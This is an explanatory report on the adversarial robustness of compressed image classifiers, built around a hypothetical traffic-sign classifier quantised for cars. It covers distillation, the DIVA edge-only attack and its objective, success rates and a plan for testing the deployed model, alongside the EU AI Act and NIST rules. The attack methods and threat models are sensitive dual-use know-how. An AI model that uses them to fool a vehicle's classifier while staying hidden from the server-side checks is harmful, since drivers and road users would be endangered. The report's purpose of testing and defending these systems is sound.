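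Some of the AutoAttack figures look unreliable. An ordinary DeiT-S kept 48.9% accuracy under PGD at 0.001 but only 0.4% under AutoAttack, while an ordinary ViT-S kept 48.1% under the same AutoAttack test. Shao, Yi and colleagues cite this DeiT-S as a weak teacher whose student is more robust, but that comparison depends on the 0.4% figure.

KDIGA also worked with a transformer teacher and a CNN student, where plain distillation had little effect. Under PGD at 0.003, a ResNet-18 taught by an ordinary ViT-S scored 2.9% with plain distillation and 32.7% with KDIGA. The teacher scored 24.6%, less than its KDIGA student, so the gradient term may help partly by making the student's gradients small, regardless of the teacher's. Training a student with a penalty on its own gradients and no teacher would test this.

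Recent work on robust distillation still relies heavily on small CNN students. Both DARD and *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) report results for ResNet-18, so the 2021 ViT-S experiment remains one of the few pieces of evidence on transformer students.

### Following the teacher closely

A student that matches its teacher's gradients should be more robust if the teacher is robust. But well-aligned gradients also let attacks transfer, so more of the attacks computed on the teacher should work on the student.

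Suppose a close student of a robust teacher has a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 with the teacher's, while a loose student has a gradient of length 5 and a cosine of 0.2. By Demontis and colleagues' first-order formula, an attack made on the teacher with a budget of $\epsilon$ raises the close student's loss by $0.9\epsilon$ and the loose student's by $1.0\epsilon$, so they are about equally exposed to it. A white-box attack raises their losses by $\epsilon$ and $5\epsilon$ respectively. In this hypothetical case, the close student is safer to deploy even though it shares far more of its teacher's weaknesses.

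The trade-off is different for an ordinary teacher, which has no robustness to pass on at the usual perturbation budgets. When Goldblum and colleagues distilled an ordinary ResNet-18, the students had a robust accuracy of 0.0%, like the teacher. Following such a teacher more closely can only make the student easier to fool with attacks computed on the teacher. Firms that distil a public ViT to save memory are usually in this situation.

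*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* offers some evidence that students that share more of their teacher's weaknesses also share more of its robustness. In its experiments, the share of adversarial examples made on the student that also fool the teacher correlates strongly with how much robustness the student gains. Its training method gives more weight to images whose attacks transfer. The correlation is for attacks from student to teacher, whereas Ojha and colleagues tested attacks from teacher to student, using ordinary teachers. Measuring both directions on students of one robust teacher would show whether shared weaknesses and shared robustness increase together.

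Researchers disagree about how closely students follow their teachers in practice. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained more than 4,000 networks on images, audio and text. As one control, they used a fake teacher that gave every class the same probability. This fake teacher often produced the most accurate students, so some of the benefit of distillation comes from regularisation rather than from anything the teacher has learned. Real teachers made students more similar to their teachers in some settings, but often only slightly, and a higher temperature reduced the similarity.

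Where students did come to resemble their teacher, agreement rose more on inputs the teacher got wrong than on those it got right. Mason-Williams and colleagues see this as a safety problem, since distillation may copy mistakes more readily than knowledge. Part of the difference could be a ceiling effect. Two independent networks already agree on most inputs that one of them gets right, so agreement there has little room to rise. Their errors overlap much less, which leaves more room for agreement to increase.

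*Distilling Adversarial Robustness Using Heterogeneous Teachers* (2024) tries to pass on robustness without also passing on one teacher's weaknesses. It uses both CNNs and ViTs as teachers and assumes that adversarial examples for one family seldom fool the other. That assumption comes from Mahmood and colleagues' 2021 results, but newer attacks transfer between the two families much more often.

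## Deploying compressed models in safety-critical systems

Suppose a supplier builds a traffic-sign classifier for cars by fine-tuning a public DeiT-S on photographs of road signs. It quantises the classifier to 8 bits for the car's camera unit and to 4 bits for a cheaper car. The 32-bit version stays on the supplier's servers, where engineers use it to check new images and investigate complaints. An attacker who wants the car to misread a stop sign will choose an attack based on which of these models they can obtain, and testing only the server model can miss some of the danger.

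### What the attacker can obtain

The public DeiT-S is the easiest model for an attacker to get. This case resembles Zhao and colleagues' example of a firm that compresses a public model for its devices, except that the supplier has also fine-tuned the model and replaced its 1,000 ImageNet classes with road signs. The attacker therefore has only the model from which the full sign classifier was fine-tuned. Fine-tuning the public model on a public collection of sign photographs would probably make it more similar to the supplier's classifier. Even without that step, attacks made on an ImageNet classifier can disrupt a model with a different task, as Naseer and colleagues found with an object detector.

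An attacker who buys the car, or a used camera unit, can try to extract the 8-bit model and attack it directly. The resulting images may also fool other products whose models were derived from the same full model. Zhao and colleagues imagine an intelligence agency that buys a consumer security camera to learn how to defeat government equipment related in this way. In the sign case, the images might also fool the 4-bit version in the cheaper car and the full model on the server. The full model doesn't drive a car, but if the supplier uses it to label uploaded images, an image that fools it could put a wrong label into the next training set.

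The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including the training data. Someone who has extracted only the weights is therefore a grey-box attacker, although most papers on compression call this a white-box attack.

Most of these papers also let the attacker change every pixel slightly, which on the road would require access to the camera's data, while a sticker on the sign would not. Guesmi and colleagues made patches on a full DeiT-B that still fooled its 8-bit version 64.8% of the time, so 8-bit quantisation alone would not make a car safe from stickers. However, they applied their patches digitally, and a real sticker also has to work as the car approaches and the sign's apparent size and angle change.

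### Attacks that fool only the edge model

An attacker may prefer an image that fools the car but not the server. Hao, Awatramani and colleagues (2022), in *A Tale of Two Models*, designed an attack for this purpose, called DIVA. For an image $x$ with true label $y$, it looks for an altered image $x'$ within the budget that maximises

$$p_{full}(y \mid x') - c\,p_{edge}(y \mid x').$$

The two terms are the probabilities that the full model and the compressed (edge) model give to the correct class. The first term keeps the full model's prediction correct, and the second makes the edge model's prediction wrong. A larger $c$ puts more weight on fooling the edge model. Hao and colleagues usually set $c$ to 1 and ran 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255.

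Such an attack can work even if the two models' gradients are closely aligned. In Demontis and colleagues' first-order account, a perturbation at right angles to the full model's gradient leaves that model's loss unchanged. If the angle between the two gradients is $\theta$, the best perturbation of this kind with an $\ell_2$ budget of $\epsilon$ raises the edge model's loss by

$$\epsilon\,\|g_{edge}\|_2 \sin\theta.$$

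An unrestricted white-box attack gains $\epsilon\|g_{edge}\|_2$. When the cosine between the two models' gradients is 0.9, the edge-only attack keeps 44% of that gain. At 0.97 it keeps 24%, so it needs about four times the budget for the same effect. Attackers often have that much budget, since Barsbey and colleagues' ordinary ViT mostly failed at 2/255, a quarter of the budget in these tests. Two models can therefore share most of their adversarial examples while other examples fool only one of them.

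Hao and colleagues tested DIVA on ResNet-50, MobileNet and DenseNet-121. They fine-tuned public ImageNet versions of these CNNs and compressed them to 8 bits with quantisation-aware training. The tests used 3,000 images that all the models classified correctly. An attack counted as a success only if it fooled the 8-bit model and the full model still classified the image correctly. The table shows the range across the three networks.

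| Attack | What the attacker has | Edge-only success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | The 8-bit model | 30.2–50.9 |
| DIVA | Both models | 92.3–97.0 |
| DIVA | The 8-bit model and an imitation of the full one | 71.1–96.2 |
| DIVA | Imitations of both models | 30.3–77.2 |

Avoiding the full model only slightly lowered the attack's success rate against the 8-bit ResNet-50, from 98.7% of images with PGD to 97.0% with DIVA. When DIVA fooled the 8-bit model, the full model almost always still classified the image correctly. With PGD, the full model was correct on only about 41% of the images, so PGD must have fooled both versions on about 58%.

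The third row of the table is closest to the case of the extracted sign classifier. The attacker trains a 32-bit network to imitate the 8-bit model and uses it in place of the hidden full model. Hao and colleagues needed 12,811 images for this, about 1% of ImageNet's training set. However, they initialized the imitating network with public ImageNet weights where possible, and the hidden model had also been fine-tuned from a public ImageNet model. The attack might do worse if the supplier had trained its full model privately from scratch.

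The result for an attacker without access to either model also depends on the measure of success. Under a stricter rule, an attack succeeds only if the edge model's wrong answer is not among the full model's five most likely classes. By that rule, DIVA with two imitation models succeeded on only 17.6% to 21% of images, less often than PGD with access to the 8-bit model.

With pruned networks a third of the original size, DIVA succeeded at least 97.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD came much closer to DIVA's success rate here, because the pruned networks disagreed with the originals on 17.1% to 33.5% of images even without an attack, compared with 6.3% to 8.1% for the quantised networks.

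Hao and colleagues also attacked a face-recognition CNN, using TensorFlow Lite to convert its 8-bit version for a phone-type processor. The converted model provides no gradients, so they used those of the quantisation-aware version. DIVA succeeded 98% of the time. A simple targeted version could not reliably make the model output a chosen wrong identity, but it narrowed the result to an average of 8.3 people out of 150. Making a model read a stop sign as a chosen speed limit would also require a targeted attack, so the untargeted rates overstate that danger.

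None of these networks was a transformer. The geometric argument does not depend on the architecture, so a compressed DeiT could have the same weakness, but these experiments don't show how large it would be.

### Why checks on the full model miss the attack

Compression changes more individual answers than a comparison of accuracy suggests. Quantisation lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy from 72.1% to 70.1%. On about 30,000 images, the full model alone was right on 1,510 and the 8-bit model alone was right on 925. Exactly one of the models was therefore wrong on 8.1% of the images, but accuracy fell by only two points because the gains and losses partly cancel. Hao and colleagues use their attack to find more cases where the two models' answers differ.

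A firm with many products may need thousands of compressed versions of one model, which makes it hard to check them all. Facebook estimated that its models ran on more than 2,000 different chips. According to Hao and colleagues, operators therefore usually validate and debug the original model.

In the sign case, a driver might report that the car did not stop at a stop sign. The engineers run the stored image through the full model on the server, which classifies the sign correctly, so they look for a fault in the camera or the brakes. A server filter that flags images the full model misclassifies would not flag this one, and adversarial tests of the full model before release would not have found the compressed model's error.

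Running the stored image through the 8-bit version would expose the failure if the image is exactly what the model received. The supplier could also run both versions on uploaded images and flag disagreements like those DIVA produces. But if the versions also disagreed on 1% of ordinary images, 100,000 ordinary uploads would set off 1,000 false alarms. An attack that fools both versions in the same way wouldn't set off an alarm, so this comparison can't replace a direct test of the edge model.

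There seems to be no public record of an attacker exploiting the differences between a compressed model and its full version in a commercial product. Researchers have, however, fooled the cameras of production cars. In a 2020 demonstration, the security firm McAfee showed that a strip of tape on a 35 mph sign made the camera of a 2016 Tesla read the limit as 85 mph. The demonstration did not test whether compression contributed to the error.

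### Bad weather and unfamiliar images

Rain, glare or a noisy sensor can also make a compressed classifier fail without any attack. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes natural robustness to such conditions, which often concerns images that differ from the training data, from robustness to attack. Rain, like random noise, isn't aligned with the model's gradient, so good results in bad weather are little evidence of robustness to attack.

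*Recti-Q* (Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin, 2026) measured how quantisation affects natural robustness, motivated by uses in robots and vehicles. It rounded the weights of three DeiT models and a ResNet-50 to 4 bits without retraining them. The table shows DeiT-S's percentage accuracy on ImageNet and on images with four kinds of damage at the highest severity. The last column shows its accuracy with the repair described below.

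| Images | 32 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 79.9 | 78.9 | – |
| Altered contrast | 39.5 | 33.8 | 36.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 33.2 | 28.9 | 29.3 |
| Shot noise | 30.4 | 26.3 | 26.7 |
| Impulse noise | 32.8 | 28.9 | 29.2 |

After quantisation, DeiT-S lost about 1% of its correct answers on undamaged images but 13% on damaged ones. Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues selected the kinds of damage with the largest losses, so the average loss over all kinds would be smaller. The difference was larger at 3 bits, where accuracy on undamaged images was still 73.6% but average accuracy over the four kinds of damage fell from 34.0% at full precision to 12.1%. An engineer who checked only accuracy on undamaged images might accept the 3-bit model.

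Kuang and Wong's 4-bit DeiT lost about 12 points on undamaged images, far more than Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues' model, probably because the latter had only its weights quantised, not its activations. Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues' results may therefore understate the losses on hardware that quantises both.

Their repair, Recti-Q, leaves the quantised model unchanged and adds a small correction at the final classifier. If $u$ is the vector of features that reaches the classifier and $W_q$ its quantised weight matrix, the new class scores are

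$$z = W_q u + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B A u.$$

$A$ reduces the features to $r$ numbers, $B$ turns these into one correction per class, and $\alpha$ scales the result. Training changes only $A$ and $B$ and uses 5% of ImageNet's ordinary training images. DeiT-S has 384 features and 1,000 classes, so with $r = 64$ the correction needs 64 × (384 + 1,000) = 88,576 weights, or about a third of a megabyte at 32 bits each. A supplier could send an update of that size to every car.

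Recti-Q recovered nearly half the accuracy lost to quantisation on images with altered contrast, but only 7% to 10% of the loss on noisy images. It may also improve accuracy in ways unrelated to quantisation. The "4-bit" ResNet-50 still took up 91.0 megabytes, compared with 97.8 for the original, so most of its weights had evidently kept their precision. Quantisation lowered its accuracy on impulse noise by only 0.15 points, yet Recti-Q raised it by 7.4 points, well above the full-precision model's, so most of that gain can't come from repairing quantisation damage. Applying the same correction to the full-precision models would show how much of DeiT's improvement does.

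Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues did not test any attacks. Recti-Q corrects only the last layer, so a perturbation that distorts the features earlier in the network would still reach the classifier. A supplier could use Recti-Q to handle poor visibility but should not count it as protection against attackers.

### A test plan for the model in the car

The supplier needs to test the model that drivers will use, in the form in which they will use it. A suitable plan has these steps:

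1. Run the final compiled model on the camera's own chip, with the camera's own resizing. A simulation on a server may round values differently, and a change in resolution can alter how well an attack transfers. Hao and colleagues followed this principle in the face-recognition test, where they computed attacks on a simulated 8-bit model and checked them on the converted one.

2. Attack the compiled model directly, with gradients that work. Chips for 8-bit models usually provide none, so the tester computes them on a matching simulation with the straight-through estimator and tries the resulting images on the chip. A label-only attack provides a second check. NIST describes white-box attacks as a way to test a system against the worst case, and includes attacks that take its defences into account.

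3. Transfer attacks from the public DeiT-S, the full sign classifier and the 4-bit version. If one of these does more damage than the direct attack at the same budget, that is a sign of gradient masking. The tester should include recent transfer attacks, since older ones may be too weak, and an edge-only attack such as DIVA.

4. Count only images that both the full and the compressed model classify correctly without an attack. Then sort the attacked images into four groups: both models right, only the edge model wrong, only the full model wrong, and both wrong. The second group shows what the server check would miss, and a single success rate would hide it.

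5. Test several perturbation budgets, starting at about 1/255, as well as stickers. A test at 8/255 alone could hide any harm from compression, because most ordinary models already fail there. Damage from weather and noise needs a separate score.

6. Repeat the tests after every recompression, including a change of bit width, compiler or training time. Hao and colleagues found that quantisation-aware training beyond two passes did not improve accuracy but made the 8-bit model disagree more often with the original. A check of accuracy alone would not have revealed that change.

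The number of images also limits what a test can rule out. If an attack fails on all 1,000 images in a random sample, its true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If only 50 of those images show stop signs, the rate on stop signs could be almost 6%. These bounds apply only to the attacks tested. NIST warns that most defences rest on experience rather than proof, so new attacks may defeat them. The supplier therefore has reason to retest when a stronger attack appears, even if the model in the car has not changed.

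If the classifier drops tokens at run time, the tester should also measure its running time and energy use under attack. NIST puts attacks that increase these in a separate class, because they make a system slow or unavailable rather than cause wrong outputs.

### Defences and their costs

Adversarial training is the main defence with a record of withstanding serious attacks. Hao and colleagues quantised an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and repeated their attacks with a perturbation budget of 8/255. PGD's edge-only success rate was 10.5%, and DIVA's was 12.8% with $c = 5$. With $c = 1.5$, DIVA did 10.1% better than PGD, which puts its rate near 21% if they mean percentage points. DIVA's rate on the ordinary ResNet-50 was about 97%. They suggest that adversarial training leaves less space between the two models' decision boundaries. The geometric argument also suggests that an attacker who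 needs most of the budget to fool the edge model has little left to avoid fooling the full one.

However, the 8-bit version of the adversarially trained network classified only 22.6% of images correctly under PGD. Its failures include some images that it would have misclassified even without the attack. The edge-only success rate was 10.5%, so the full model was also wrong on most of the images that the 8-bit version misclassified. Adversarial training made the failures easier to notice on the server but did not prevent most of them.

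Adversarial training with a ten-step attack on every training image needs about eleven forward and backward passes through the network for each update, instead of one. It also usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, by 18 points for Goldblum and colleagues' ResNet-18.

In a car, lower clean accuracy is itself a safety problem. Suppose adversarial training raises the error rate on ordinary signs by one percentage point and lowers it on attacked signs by 50 points. It then reduces total errors only if attackers have altered more than about 2% of the signs that cars meet. The number of errors isn't all that matters, because an attacker can choose a dangerous junction and fool every car of the same model that passes. But a supplier should work out this trade-off before accepting a large loss of clean accuracy.

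The supplier can train adversarially before compression or during it. Training the full model first takes less work, since every version can be compressed from the same robust model. Compression may then undo part of the benefit, as it did when Barsbey and colleagues pruned and fine-tuned an adversarially trained network. Training during compression, or distilling a robust teacher with attacked images, trains the weights that will go into the car, but the supplier has to repeat it for each version. This is feasible with two versions, while a firm with thousands would probably have to train the full model adversarially and test a sample of the compressed ones.

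Easier measures help less. Encrypting the model file makes extraction harder, but Hao and colleagues' attack often worked even when the attacker had only imitations of the original and compressed models. Giving each car a differently compressed version prevents an attacker from relying on a single model, but Yang and colleagues' results suggest that one attack can often fool models with several different bit widths.

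An adversarial image can't fool a backup that doesn't use the image. For example, a car could compare the classifier's answer with the speed limit or stop sign recorded on a map, and slow down or alert the driver if they differ. However, the map may be out of date or lack a temporary sign. A second image model is weaker protection, because Mahmood and colleagues showed that an attacker with access to both a ViT and a CNN can usually fool both with one image.

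### What laws and standards require

The EU's AI Act is the most direct legal text on the subject. Article 15 (reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page) requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, and mentions backups as one way to achieve robustness. Paragraph 5 covers deliberate attacks and requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples and other threats. The article sets no perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy.

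The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, postponed these duties. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers.

The sign classifier does not come directly under Article 15 on either date. The laws on approving new types of vehicle are in Section B of Annex I. The amended Article 2, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, applies only a short list of the Act's articles to high-risk AI in Section B products, and Article 15 is not on it. The original Act also left out Article 15 for these products, according to the copy kept by the research group ETO.

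Article 109 of the AI Act adds a clause to the EU's vehicle safety regulation. The clause requires the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts detailed rules on AI safety components in vehicles, according to the Commission's *Article 109* page. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), by FPF, a think tank on data and technology law, gives 27 July 2026 as the date from which the clause applies. The clause binds the Commission, so a carmaker's obligations depend on the vehicle rules the Commission adopts.

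The Omnibus also clarifies that an AI system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, but not if it is used solely for convenience or for assistance unrelated to safety. A classifier that brakes the car at stop signs would presumably qualify. The case is less clear for one that only shows a reminder on the dashboard, since its failure could still mislead the driver.

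Robots like those Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues have in mind may be regulated in the same way as cars. The legal explainer *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* notes that the Omnibus moved the machinery regulation from Section A to Section B. Article 15 still applies directly to the uses in Annex III, including safety components used to manage road traffic. A compressed classifier in a roadside signal controller could therefore be subject to stricter requirements under the AI Act than the same classifier in a car.

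Neither Article 15 nor Article 109 mentions compression. If a provider compresses a high-risk system before selling it, the compressed version is the system on the market, so the natural reading is that it has to meet Article 15. Robustness tests of the full model alone would then be weak evidence of compliance. For changes after the sale, the closest rule is the Act's general one on substantial modification, which requires a new conformity assessment if a change affects compliance with the high-risk requirements and the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment. Compression that lowered robustness could therefore trigger a new assessment, but someone would have to test the compressed model to know whether robustness had fallen.

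Under the Omnibus, when a firm takes over another provider's system and becomes responsible for it under Article 25, the first provider must usually tell the firm about known limitations and failure modes, and give it the technical access it needs for testing. This doesn't apply if the first provider has clearly specified that its system is not to become a high-risk one. A separate duty on component suppliers exempts most free and open-source components. A firm that builds on a free public DeiT-S may therefore receive no robustness information from the publisher and have to do all the tests itself.

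Unlike the EU's rules, NIST's taxonomy is voluntary guidance. Its previous edition, from January 2024, warned that quantised models inherit the original model's vulnerabilities and add weaknesses of their own. The warning was general and included no test for models quantised after evaluation.

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It builds on older standards for hazards caused by malfunctions and by systems that work as designed but not well enough, such as a classifier that cannot read a sign in fog. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. The main standard for deliberate attacks on vehicles is ISO/SAE 21434, so a carmaker that followed only ISO/PAS 8800 could leave such attacks out of its safety case.
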